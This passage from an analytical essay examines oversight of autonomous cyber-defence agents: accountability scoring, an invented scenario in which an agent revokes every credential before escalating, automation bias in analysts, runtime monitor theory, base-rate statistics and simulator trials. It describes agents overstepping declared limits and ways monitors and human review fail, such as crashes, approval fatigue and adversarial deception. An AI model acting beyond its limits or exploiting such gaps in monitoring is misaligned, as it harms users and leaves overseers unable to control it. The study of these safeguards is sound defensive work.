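Each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* are policy choices. If all three are 1, the probability is 0.6 and the due-care conditions are met, an action within the limits scores 0 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, and an action outside them scores 1 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4.

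The score indicates how strongly the evidence makes the owner accountable for the action. Kang and colleagues call it "a measurement model, not a damages function", so a score of 1.4 doesn't mean that the owner pays 3.5 times as much as for a score of 0.4. The score doesn't measure how much harm the action did, so isolating one laptop can get the same score as isolating a whole data centre. It also doesn't measure whether the agent was right about the attack or how much responsibility the vendor bears.

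The weights matter a great deal. When they are equal, an action that stays within the limits but that nobody could have overridden scores 1.0, the same as an action that goes outside the limits but that somebody could certainly have overridden, though many people would consider the second worse.

A company with a probability of 0.6 would also fail SecODD's separate test of human intervention. That test requires the 95th percentile of override latency to be within *τ*<sub>O</sub>, so at least 95 per cent of overrides must come in time. If reviewers also treated this as a failure of due care, the two scores would rise to 1.4 and 2.4.

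### The lockout after clock drift

Scenario B shows what happens when a person hears about an action too late. A company has an agent that protects login credentials and can revoke everyone's at once. Many employees sign in with one-time codes, which the phone and the server each calculate from a shared secret and the current time. After maintenance, the clocks drift apart, so the phones' codes no longer match the server's. The agent detects a burst of failed logins and classifies it as credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on many accounts. It revokes everyone's credentials and only then escalates to a person.

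By that time everyone has lost access, so the person can restore accounts but can't prevent the outage. The revocation would probably make the original fault worse too. Employees who had signed in before the drift could have carried on working, but they now need a new code, which the server rejects. The people with authority to override the agent may need to log in through the same system.

Kang and colleagues find four failures: the agent received no signal that maintenance was under way, nobody had tested it for clock drift, the escalation came late, and there was no cap on how many accounts it could lock. The action was outside the declared limits and nobody could intervene in time, so the first two terms of the score are positive. The agent loses its authority over high-impact actions.

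They propose three remedies:

- The agent does not get the power to revoke credentials across the whole organisation by default.
- The SOC supervisor and the owner of the identity system must both approve any high-impact action on accounts.
- During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent drops to the advisory or halt state. Milder measures take the place of revocation, such as slowing down login attempts, blocking suspicious sources, asking users for extra proof of identity or putting a hold on selected accounts.

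Removing the power is the most reliable of these, because it works even if nobody notices the clock fault. Requiring two approvals makes a timely response less likely. If each person answers within ten minutes 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both do so only 64 per cent of the time. This lower rate is acceptable if the milder measures hold off a real attack in the meantime. Extra proof would not help in this case if it is another one-time code. An agent in the halt state can't apply the milder measures, so the company needs a person or a simple fixed rule to apply them.

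Scenario B is invented, but the Entra lockouts of April 2025 resembled it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) traces one lockout through the audit log. A Microsoft component unfamiliar to the writer appeared in the organisation's system at 05:00:42 on 19 April and forced the account to sign in again at 05:01. No administrator could have objected in that time. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* adds that Microsoft was giving customers different explanations.

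### How well people check an agent

A drill tests whether a qualified person can reach the controls in time, but not whether they would recognise a wrong action. The approvers in Scenario B, for example, might have looked at the same burst of failed logins and agreed with the agent.

Bono's trial tested this by planting errors. One group of analysts could see the agent's verdict and its reasons, while a control group worked without the agent. Each queue contained one harmless email that the agent called malicious and one malicious email that it called harmless. The table gives the share of analysts' decisions that matched the agent's verdict:

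| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

A request to approve containment is similar to a verdict of "malicious". Analysts accepted 54 per cent of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, but the control group made the same mistake 48 per cent of the time, and the difference could easily be chance. The errors seem to have come mainly from the emails being hard to judge. Bono's conclusion that analysts were not rubber-stamping these verdicts is fair, but they still caught fewer than half of the agent's false alarms. If analysts caught the same share in the company with 200 drills, the chance that someone overrides a wrong action in time would be about 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.28.

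The agent misled analysts when it called emails "harmless", nearly tripling the share of malicious emails they missed. If an agent wrongly reports that the renaming on the application server is an approved migration, a supervisor may well accept the report while the ransomware keeps running.

Bono, who works for Microsoft, recommends that analysts stop reviewing emails the agent has judged harmless, since the analysts mostly agree with it. This would save a lot of time, because each analyst spent about 36 minutes on 20 such emails and caught an average of 0.5 attacks. But any attacks the agent missed would then go unnoticed, and catching them may be worth the time.

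The tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it is called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Other experiments agree:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, while good advice corrected a mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.
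- In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an estimated 18.2 per cent of the general public followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task, against 8.3 per cent of cadets at the American military academy West Point.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that many of the studies that found automation bias paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of it, or none. But Bono's subjects were such experts, and the false "harmless" verdicts still misled them.

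### Fatigue and loss of practice

Analysts in a SOC also have far more to check than the subjects of an experiment. At two minutes each, the 1,010 daily alerts in the earlier example would take 34 hours to check, which is more than four analysts can do in eight-hour shifts. Banstola, Irving and colleagues describe this work as monotonous in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) and say it contributes to fatigue and to analysts leaving.

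Requests for approval add to the workload, and people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging or mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests. In 31 cases the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often approval works. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, had worried about permissions after reading horror stories, but paid less attention once the requests became familiar.

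Experience may change how people supervise agents, not simply weaken their supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. This favours supervising agents over approving every action, at least when the work is slow enough to interrupt. The same document mentions a danger specific to security: attackers could flood reviewers with requests until the reviewers stop paying attention.

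Supervisors may also lose the skill they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more an automatic system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they must take over. If an agent handles every ransomware incident for two years, a new analyst may never have handled one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and making the software slow people down at important decisions. Their work is a position paper, and much of its recent evidence comes from programming and writing. Slowing people down is also more suitable when they are deciding whether to wipe a server than when they are deciding whether to isolate one.

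Good design can make an AI assistant's work easier to check. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's SOC, where two researchers worked as analysts and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. It presents evidence as an analyst would, with screenshots of its lookups. Analysts reused its output in more than 90 per cent of cases, and those who used it most saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time. The high rate of reuse could mean that the assistant was reliable or that analysts trusted it too much. Because the assistant could only read data, a mistake in its investigation wasted time but changed nothing on the network. An analyst with only seconds to approve an isolation would not have time to study the screenshots.

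An owner can check whether approval is working. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people reject or edit a proposal, and planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. If SecODD adopted this, a drill would count as a success only if the person also recognised that the action was wrong.

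*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work, partly because analysts know the context and recognise unfamiliar threats. People are poor at checking hundreds of alerts quickly, so owners should save analysts' attention for the few decisions where context matters and there is time to use it.

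### What the joint guidance advises

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced on 1 May. The document, which the Australian Signals Directorate hosts, advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now. On human control it recommends that:

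- the system's designers or operators decide when an action needs approval, and never leave this to the agent
- a person approves every high-impact action beforehand, including system resets and the deletion of critical records
- requests to delete logs wait until a person has reviewed them
- the agent stops and refers the matter to a person when it is uncertain
- organisations extend an agent's autonomy gradually, and withdraw it after failures

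The rule that the agent must not decide when to ask a human is especially important, because an agent that confidently mistakes a migration for ransomware would have no reason to ask.

Taken literally, though, the guidance rules out most automatic containment by language-model agents. Isolating a production server is a high-impact action, so a person would have to approve it, and the files would keep disappearing until they did. Because the guidance is mainly about systems built on language models, an organisation can reduce the conflict by letting the language model investigate while a simple fixed rule carries out a few pre-approved containment steps. The fixed rule would still need limits and a way to undo its actions.

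The cautious advice seems right for an organisation with no experience of these agents, but it will be harder to follow for one that faces attacks at night with nobody on duty.

### Who answers for an automatic action

An agent can't be dismissed for a mistake as an administrator can. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that when an agent goes wrong, the institution can act only on the people and arrangements around it, so the people who set it up have to answer for it. The NCSC's summary of the joint guidance, reprinted by New Business, holds humans accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences. It says that before connecting an agent to real systems, organisations should decide who can stop it and give that person a reason to do so. A night analyst who expects blame for every interruption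 will hesitate to stop the agent.

SecODD divides responsibility among several organisations by recording each one's role, authority, duties and evidence:

| Role | Authority | Duties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, through its SOC supervisor | Demand a handover, halt the agent, suspend its authority | Write the limits, ratify high-impact actions, rehearse override and rollback | Versions of the limits, records of acknowledgements and drills |
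| Vendor | Issue safety updates, withdraw faulty playbooks | Test the agent within its limits, disclose known weaknesses | Model and policy versions, test reports |
| Managed security provider (a company hired to watch the network) | Hold actions that await approval | Monitor as agreed, preserve data, help investigators | Log of escalations, service reports |

After an incident, investigators use these rows to find which safeguard failed and who could have prevented the failure. In Scenario B, the owner would be responsible for giving the agent the power to revoke every credential, and the vendor might be responsible for selling the agent without ever testing it with a drifting clock.

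A company can claim that it took due care only if it meets seven conditions:

1. It has declared its limits and forbidden actions, with version numbers.
2. It has authorised high-impact actions in advance and provided for timely human review.
3. Independent testers have attacked the system and run it in shadow mode, where it makes proposals but cannot act.
4. It keeps tamper-evident logs.
5. It installs safety updates by the vendor's deadline.
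6. It has several ways to override the agent and rehearses override and rollback regularly.
7. It reports incidents to the responsible authority at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues call this set of conditions a Mitigation Safe Harbor, but they make clear that it provides no automatic legal immunity.

A tamper-evident log reveals later changes. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

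*h<sub>n</sub>* = hash(entry *n*, *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

If someone alters entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the owner should also send copies to a machine that the agent cannot change. For high-impact systems, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel, which lets data leave the agent's network but lets no commands back in. These measures don't check whether an entry was correct when it was written, so if the agent records a migration as ransomware, the log preserves that mistake.

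SecODD also requires at least two independent ways to halt the agent. An operator might have a stop button in the SOC's console and a separate switch that cuts the agent's network connection. If both need the company's normal login, Scenario B would disable them together. Turner reports the NCSC's warning that operators may have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the language model, as well as stop its process.

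Nobody has yet calibrated SecODD's thresholds against a working SOC. The requirement that 95 per cent of the necessary records be available after an incident, for example, is a default that each owner can change. Kang and colleagues say that the thresholds and the score's weights need data from drills, shadow-mode tests and real incidents. The time allowed for an override matters most. A company that allows an hour will report a much higher intervention probability than one that allows five minutes, even if its staff are slower. The owner should therefore base that time on how soon a wrong action does serious harm, which may be an hour for a receptionist's laptop and less than a minute for the hospital alarm server.

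## What can be verified and what the guarantees assume

A drill can show that a safeguard usually works. For some rules, an owner can also get a proof that the agent will never break them, whatever it decides to do. Three papers published between 2000 and 2012 establish fairly precisely for which rules such a proof is possible and for which it is not.

### Monitors that can only refuse

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a program can enforce by monitoring another program and stopping it just before a violation. Firewalls work this way, and so does REGARD. Schneider treats each run of the monitored program as a sequence of steps, which may go on for ever. He proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. If *P* is the set of runs that obey the rule, then

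*σ* ∉ *P* ⇒ there is a number *i* such that *σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ *P* for every *τ*

If a run *σ* breaks the rule, it does so within some finite number of steps *i*, and no continuation *τ* of those steps can repair the violation.

The result follows from the monitor's limits. The monitor observes only one run, so it can enforce only rules that a single run can break. A ban on leaking secrets is not such a rule, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. The monitor also cannot see future steps, so it must stop an unfinished run that is unacceptable, even if the next step would have corrected it, because that step may never come. Finally, it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, because otherwise it would never reject it.

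In one of Schneider's examples, a seller takes payment for a service. Once the seller has the money, a monitor can block every action except delivering the service. It cannot make the seller deliver, because if the seller does nothing, there is no action to block.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is the rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but the passing of time causes the violation, and a monitor cannot stop time. If the wait is measured in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce the rule by halting the program before it takes too many, although the user still doesn't get the resource.

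Schneider's monitor halts the whole program, which would be a poor way to control a defence agent during an attack. A monitor can instead block only the action that would break a rule and let the agent choose another. Schneider shows that this option does not enlarge the set of rules that monitors can enforce.

### Monitors that can add and withhold actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors with two more powers in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). These monitors can insert actions that the program never requested, and they can withhold a requested action while letting the program continue as if it had happened. Enforcement must be sound, meaning that whatever takes effect obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor does not change the meaning of runs that already obey the rule.

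Suppose an owner requires the agent to redirect customers to a backup whenever it isolates the web server. This is not a safety property, because isolating the server breaks the requirement only until the redirection happens. A monitor with the extra powers can withhold the isolation until the agent has requested the redirection, then carry out both together. Databases handle transactions similarly.

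Ligatti and colleagues prove that such a monitor can enforce any rule that is an "infinite renewal property", provided that the rule allows doing nothing and a computer can decide whether any finite run obeys it. A rule is an infinite renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's beginnings obey it. In the proof, the monitor withholds actions until they complete an acceptable beginning, then lets them all through. If acceptable beginnings keep coming, every action eventually takes effect; otherwise, the output ends at the last acceptable one.

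This class includes all safety properties and many other rules, but not "every resource that the program opens is eventually closed". A program with two or more resources can always open the next one before it closes the last. Every resource is then eventually closed, but at least one is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where the actions so far satisfy the rule and it can let them through. The same would happen with "every isolated host is eventually released" if isolations overlapped.

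The extra powers have practical limits. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email if the program needs the reply. Similarly, it couldn't pretend to isolate a server if the defence agent then checked whether the server's traffic had stopped. The monitor also can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have.

### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

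Schneider had shown that some safety properties are unenforceable without saying exactly which. In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, settled this for monitors that can stop a program but cannot insert actions. They divide events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and events that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A rule is enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions:

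1. Every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, and that beginning does not end with an event the monitor can only observe.
2. A computer can decide whether any finite sequence of events is the beginning of a run that obeys the rule.
3. The empty run, in which nothing has happened yet, obeys the rule.

The first condition matters most, and Basin and colleagues illustrate it with two rules about time. One rule bars logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it because only a login can break it, and the monitor can refuse logins. The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor cannot enforce this one. If three ticks have passed without a delivery, one may still come in time, so the monitor has to let the run continue. A fourth tick without a delivery then breaks the rule, and the monitor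 cannot refuse a tick.

They also show that if the rule is written as a finite automaton (a diagram with finitely many states), a program can determine whether it is enforceable, though checking large rules can take a great deal of computation. For automata with an unlimited stack of memory, no program can decide the question in every case. Most limits on a defence agent are simple enough to write as finite automata, so an owner could find out before deployment which of them a refusing monitor can guarantee.

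### Three rules for a defence agent

These results give different answers for three rules that an owner might well write on the same page:

| Rule | What breaks it | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| At most five isolations in any ten minutes | A sixth isolation | The power to refuse an isolation |
| Every isolated host is released within thirty minutes | The clock | The power to release a host itself |
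| Never isolate a healthy host | Isolating a host that happens to be healthy | A fact that it cannot observe |

The cap on isolations is easy to enforce. The monitor stores the times of the last five isolations it permitted and refuses a new one if the oldest of the five was less than ten minutes ago. If the agent requested a sixth isolation within ten minutes of the first, all five stored times would be less than ten minutes old, so the monitor would refuse. This proof works for any agent, including one under an attacker's control. It is short because the cap only becomes easier to satisfy as time passes.

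The release rule has the same form as the delivery deadline. If the agent isolates a host at 14:05 and does nothing more, it breaks the rule at 14:35 without attempting anything the monitor could refuse. Halting the agent would make matters worse, since a halted agent can't release the host. The monitor therefore needs a clock and the power to release the host itself. Basin's monitor has a clock but cannot insert actions. Ligatti's can insert them, but only in response to something the program attempts, so enforcing the release rule requires combining the two. The monitor also needs the right password and a working connection to whatever is isolating the host. If a release can take two minutes, the monitor must order it by 14:33.

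An owner can avoid most of this by changing the rule. If the firewall can run its own timer, the monitor can block any isolation order that isn't set to expire within thirty minutes. A monitor that can only block actions can enforce this rule because it concerns only what the agent does. The guarantee that the host will be reconnected then depends on the firewall.

Using several monitors is also harder when they can insert actions. Schneider shows that monitors which only block actions can be combined and still enforce all their rules, because an action goes through only if every monitor permits it. But suppose one monitor releases hosts by changing firewall rules, and another allows at most five firewall changes in ten minutes. If a sixth release is due within that time, the first monitor orders it and the second blocks it. The owner has to exempt releases from the limit or verify the two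 rules together.

Giving the monitor more power does not help it enforce the rule about healthy hosts. Suppose two servers send it the same records, but one has ransomware and the other is going through a migration. The monitor has to give the same answer for both, which will be wrong for one of them. It could enforce the rule by refusing every isolation, but then it would block the correct ones and fail the test of transparency.

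In place of a rule against isolating healthy hosts, the monitor can enforce a substitute based on facts it can observe, such as "never isolate a host unless the ransomware detector has raised an alarm". The owner can then have a proof that the substitute holds, but only a statistical estimate of how often the agent still isolates a healthy host.

### How often an alarm is right

The statistics are discouraging. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that the rate of false alarms is what limits an intrusion detector's performance, because attacks are so rare among the events it examines. If *a* is the share of events that belong to attacks, *d* is the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, then

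share of alarms that are right = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

The detector in the earlier example examined a million events a day, ten of them from attacks, and raised about 1,000 false alarms. If it catches 99 per cent of attacks and the agent acts once on each alarm, about 1 per cent of the agent's actions are right. The table shows the effect of improving the detector or adding another:

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share right |
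|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| It catches every attack | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| It wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 10,000 | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Original, plus an equally good independent detector that must agree | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| The same pair, but 200 harmless events set off both | 9.8 | 201 | 5% |

Reducing false alarms makes a large difference, whereas catching the last 1 per cent of attacks makes almost none, but the detector would have to improve a great deal. In the earlier cost example, isolating a server at once was worthwhile only if the chance of ransomware was above 20 per cent. An alert from this detector would meet that threshold only if the detector flagged no more than about one harmless event in 25,000.

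The result also depends on what counts as an event. If 900 of the 1,000 false alarms come from a single migration, an agent that acts once per server makes 101 mistakes instead of 1,000, and about 9 per cent of its actions are right, still far below 20 per cent.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies", which delay the response so that more evidence can arrive. Waiting is sensible with an intruder who spends weeks exploring a network, but it gives ransomware that encrypts 50 files a second time to do more damage.

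### When a second indicator helps

Adding a second detector helps far more than any likely improvement to the first. If the second detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events and its errors are independent of the first's, it repeats only one of the 1,000 false alarms, and the pair still catches about 98 per cent of attacks. About one in eleven isolations would then affect a healthy host.

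All of this assumes that the two detectors raise false alarms independently, which is not true if a migration sets off both. If 200 of the 1,000 false alarms have a shared cause, the share of correct actions falls from 91 to about 5 per cent. This problem would not show up in the second detector's advertised error rate, because those 200 events are only 0.02 per cent of the million and the detector can still have an overall false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The relevant figure is the second detector's error rate on events that have already caused a false alarm in the first.

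An owner can measure that rate by running the second detector on 1,000 of the first one's false alarms. To reach the 20 per cent threshold, the second detector may flag at most 39 of them. The sample should include migrations, backups and software updates, since these are the harmless events most likely to trigger false alarms in both detectors.

Independence can also fail during an attack. If both detectors run on the infected machine, an intruder with administrator rights may be able to disable them. Disabling one is enough to stop the agent from acting, because the agent acts only when both detectors agree. The owner could let the agent take a mild step, such as calling an analyst, whenever one detector raises an alarm and the other has stopped reporting.

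### Five assumptions behind a proof

Some properties, such as the cap on isolations, can be proved, but the proofs rely on assumptions about the real world, any of which can be false even if the proof is correct.

The guarantees assume that the policy is right. A policy can be wrong because the requirements were translated badly into formal rules, or because the requirements themselves were inadequate. For example, an agent that does nothing obeys every rule that begins with "never", so an owner could have twenty proven rules of this kind and still lose every file to ransomware. The policy therefore also needs duties, such as a rule that someone or some component must contain the host or call an analyst within a minute of a confirmed infection. A monitor that can only refuse actions cannot enforce such a deadline, but one with a clock could call the analyst itself. Schneider suggests testing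 a formal rule by deriving its consequences, trying it on scenarios and building a prototype.

The guarantees assume that the model matches the network. In the example of replicas B and C, a shield that lacked the maintenance date would have allowed an outage, and so would one whose model still included C after a team had retired it. The owner can have a program compare the model with the network every few minutes and restrict the agent to giving advice when the two differ. The model can still be wrong between checks, or about anything the program cannot measure.

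Researchers have paid little attention to how long such evidence stays valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern. They found 105 on how agents behave and only 14 on whether a result still holds as the agent or its surroundings change. They recommend renewing the evidence throughout an agent's life instead of treating correctness as settled before deployment.

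The evidence behind a response has to be genuine. If an attacker stages an emergency and provokes a harmful response that the rules permit, the proof still holds, but the owner suffers the damage. An attacker may also mislead the agent into defending badly. In Meijer's master's thesis, *The Art of Digital Deception* (2024), an adversary trained to mislead a defence agent in a simulated network reduced the agent's ability to protect the target server by more than 40 per cent. The agent had performed well against the simulator's standard attackers, so good results against predictable opponents are weak evidence of how an agent will cope with one that adapts to it. Owners can include adaptive attackers in training and testing, and can require evidence from a separate machine, as for emergency rules, but neither measure gives complete protection. Limiting what any single response can do is more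 dependable, because the limits hold even when the evidence is false.

The guarantee assumes that the monitor stays intact. Like Anderson, Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, but an ordinary crash can also defeat it. Suppose the monitor permits five isolations at 14:05, crashes at 14:06 and restarts at 14:07 with no memory of them. The agent can then isolate five more hosts, leaving the company with ten offline despite a proven cap of five. To prevent this, the monitor could store the isolation times on a separate machine. It could instead refuse all isolations for ten minutes after a restart, which preserves the cap but lets any ransomware spread in the meantime. The proof covers the rule's logic but not the code that implements it, which is another reason to keep the monitor small.

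The permitted actions of several agents have to be harmless together. Suppose one agent guards replica B and another guards replica C, and each may isolate its own replica as long as the other one is online. If both check at the same moment, each finds the other replica online and isolates its own. The service is then down, although neither agent broke its rule. Schneider recommends splitting a policy among the components it concerns, which works if each part depends only on events at one component, but the requirement that at least one replica stay online depends on events at both.

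A single monitor could decide for both replicas, one request at a time. Alternatively, the agents could share one token that permits its holder to isolate a replica. If the agent guarding B holds the token, C stays connected, even if C is infected. Either design prevents the agents from isolating both replicas at once, but if the connection between the sites fails, an agent may be unable to get permission while malware spreads. The owner has to choose between a possible outage and a possible infection, as with the shield that could not satisfy both requirements.

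Agents can also undo each other's work. If a defence agent isolates a server and a separate program that keeps services running reconnects it, the two may repeat this for hours. Each action is permitted, and testing either program alone would not reveal the problem. Mirto and colleagues note that failures in agent systems often come from how components interact, so tests have to include the whole system.

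### Agents that move between networks

Proofs do not cover how well an agent chooses among its permitted actions, so owners depend on tests for that. Most tests of agents trained by reinforcement learning take place in simulators, and the agents have usually learned to defend one particular computer network. In a typical design, the size of the agent's neural network depends on the number of computers it defends, so it is the wrong size once a company adds a laptop.

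Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, address this with a set of extensions called TERLA. The agent converts its observations into a graph of the network, then condenses the graph into 70 numbers, however large the network is. It uses these numbers to choose one of five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host" (wipe it and reload a clean copy). A fixed rule then picks the host, giving priority to hosts with alerts about both a malicious process and a malicious connection.

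They tested TERLA in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated network in which five agents each defend a separate part. The simulator includes false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary users, and the agents lose points when attackers or defensive actions disrupt the users' work. The average scores over 100 rounds were:

| Defence | Average score | Improvement over no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6,650 | 0% |
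| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Standard agents, one trained for each part | −2,825 | 58% |
| TERLA agents, one trained for each part | −2,773 | 58% |
| One TERLA agent, copied to every part | −2,048 | 69% |

The single agent did best, probably because it learned from all five parts of the network at once. TERLA agents also acted only 6 to 7 per cent of the time, whereas the standard agents acted about a third of the time. Acting less often is an advantage because it gives an agent fewer chances to interrupt somebody's work.

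The result is good evidence that one agent can handle networks of different shapes and sizes. It is weaker evidence that the agent could defend an unfamiliar company, because it had trained on the same five parts that it later defended, although the number of active computers varied from round to round. How often false alarms occur and what each action does also depend on the simulator's settings. Re-imaging a host takes five steps in the simulator, but on a real server it may take hours or fail.

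TERLA agents chose re-imaging most often, which is among the most disruptive actions available. The scores used in training did not explicitly penalise it, though the scores in the table did. A single score also combines the harm done by attackers and by the agent, so an owner can't tell from it how many healthy hosts the agent wiped. Under TERLA's targeting rule, a healthy server with both kinds of false alert would be among the first targets.

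Dudman and Bull sensibly recommend next testing the agent on an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system, with the agent limited to giving advice. An emulated network runs real software on virtual machines, so the alerts would come from an actual detector instead of probabilities that the simulator's designers chose.

### Trials on harmless traffic

Even tests that emulate an attack leave out the harmless events that make up nearly all of an agent's work. In the PocketAgents trials, for example, every run included an attack. Harmless traffic is also the easiest to test on, because an owner can run the agent in shadow mode on the real network.

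If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. In the base-rate example, the agent had to be wrong about no more than one harmless event in 25,000. To show this, it would have to process 75,000 harmless events without proposing a wrong isolation, which takes less than two hours at a million events a day.

But events on a quiet afternoon are far from independent, and two hours of them are little evidence of how the agent will behave on the night of a migration. For that, each migration counts as one trial. If the agent makes no mistakes in 30 migrations, its error rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, and many companies would need years to carry out that many. Owners can collect trials faster by replaying records of old migrations or staging new ones on an emulated copy of the server, though a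 copy may lack the odd connections that cause trouble on the real one.

Shadow mode has two other limits. Somebody has to establish that the traffic was harmless, since an unnoticed intruder would make a correct proposal look like a mistake. And because the agent's proposals never take effect, the trial cannot show whether the rollback works or how other software responds when a server suddenly disappears. An owner could test those separately by deliberately isolating a few unimportant machines, with their users' agreement, and timing their recovery.
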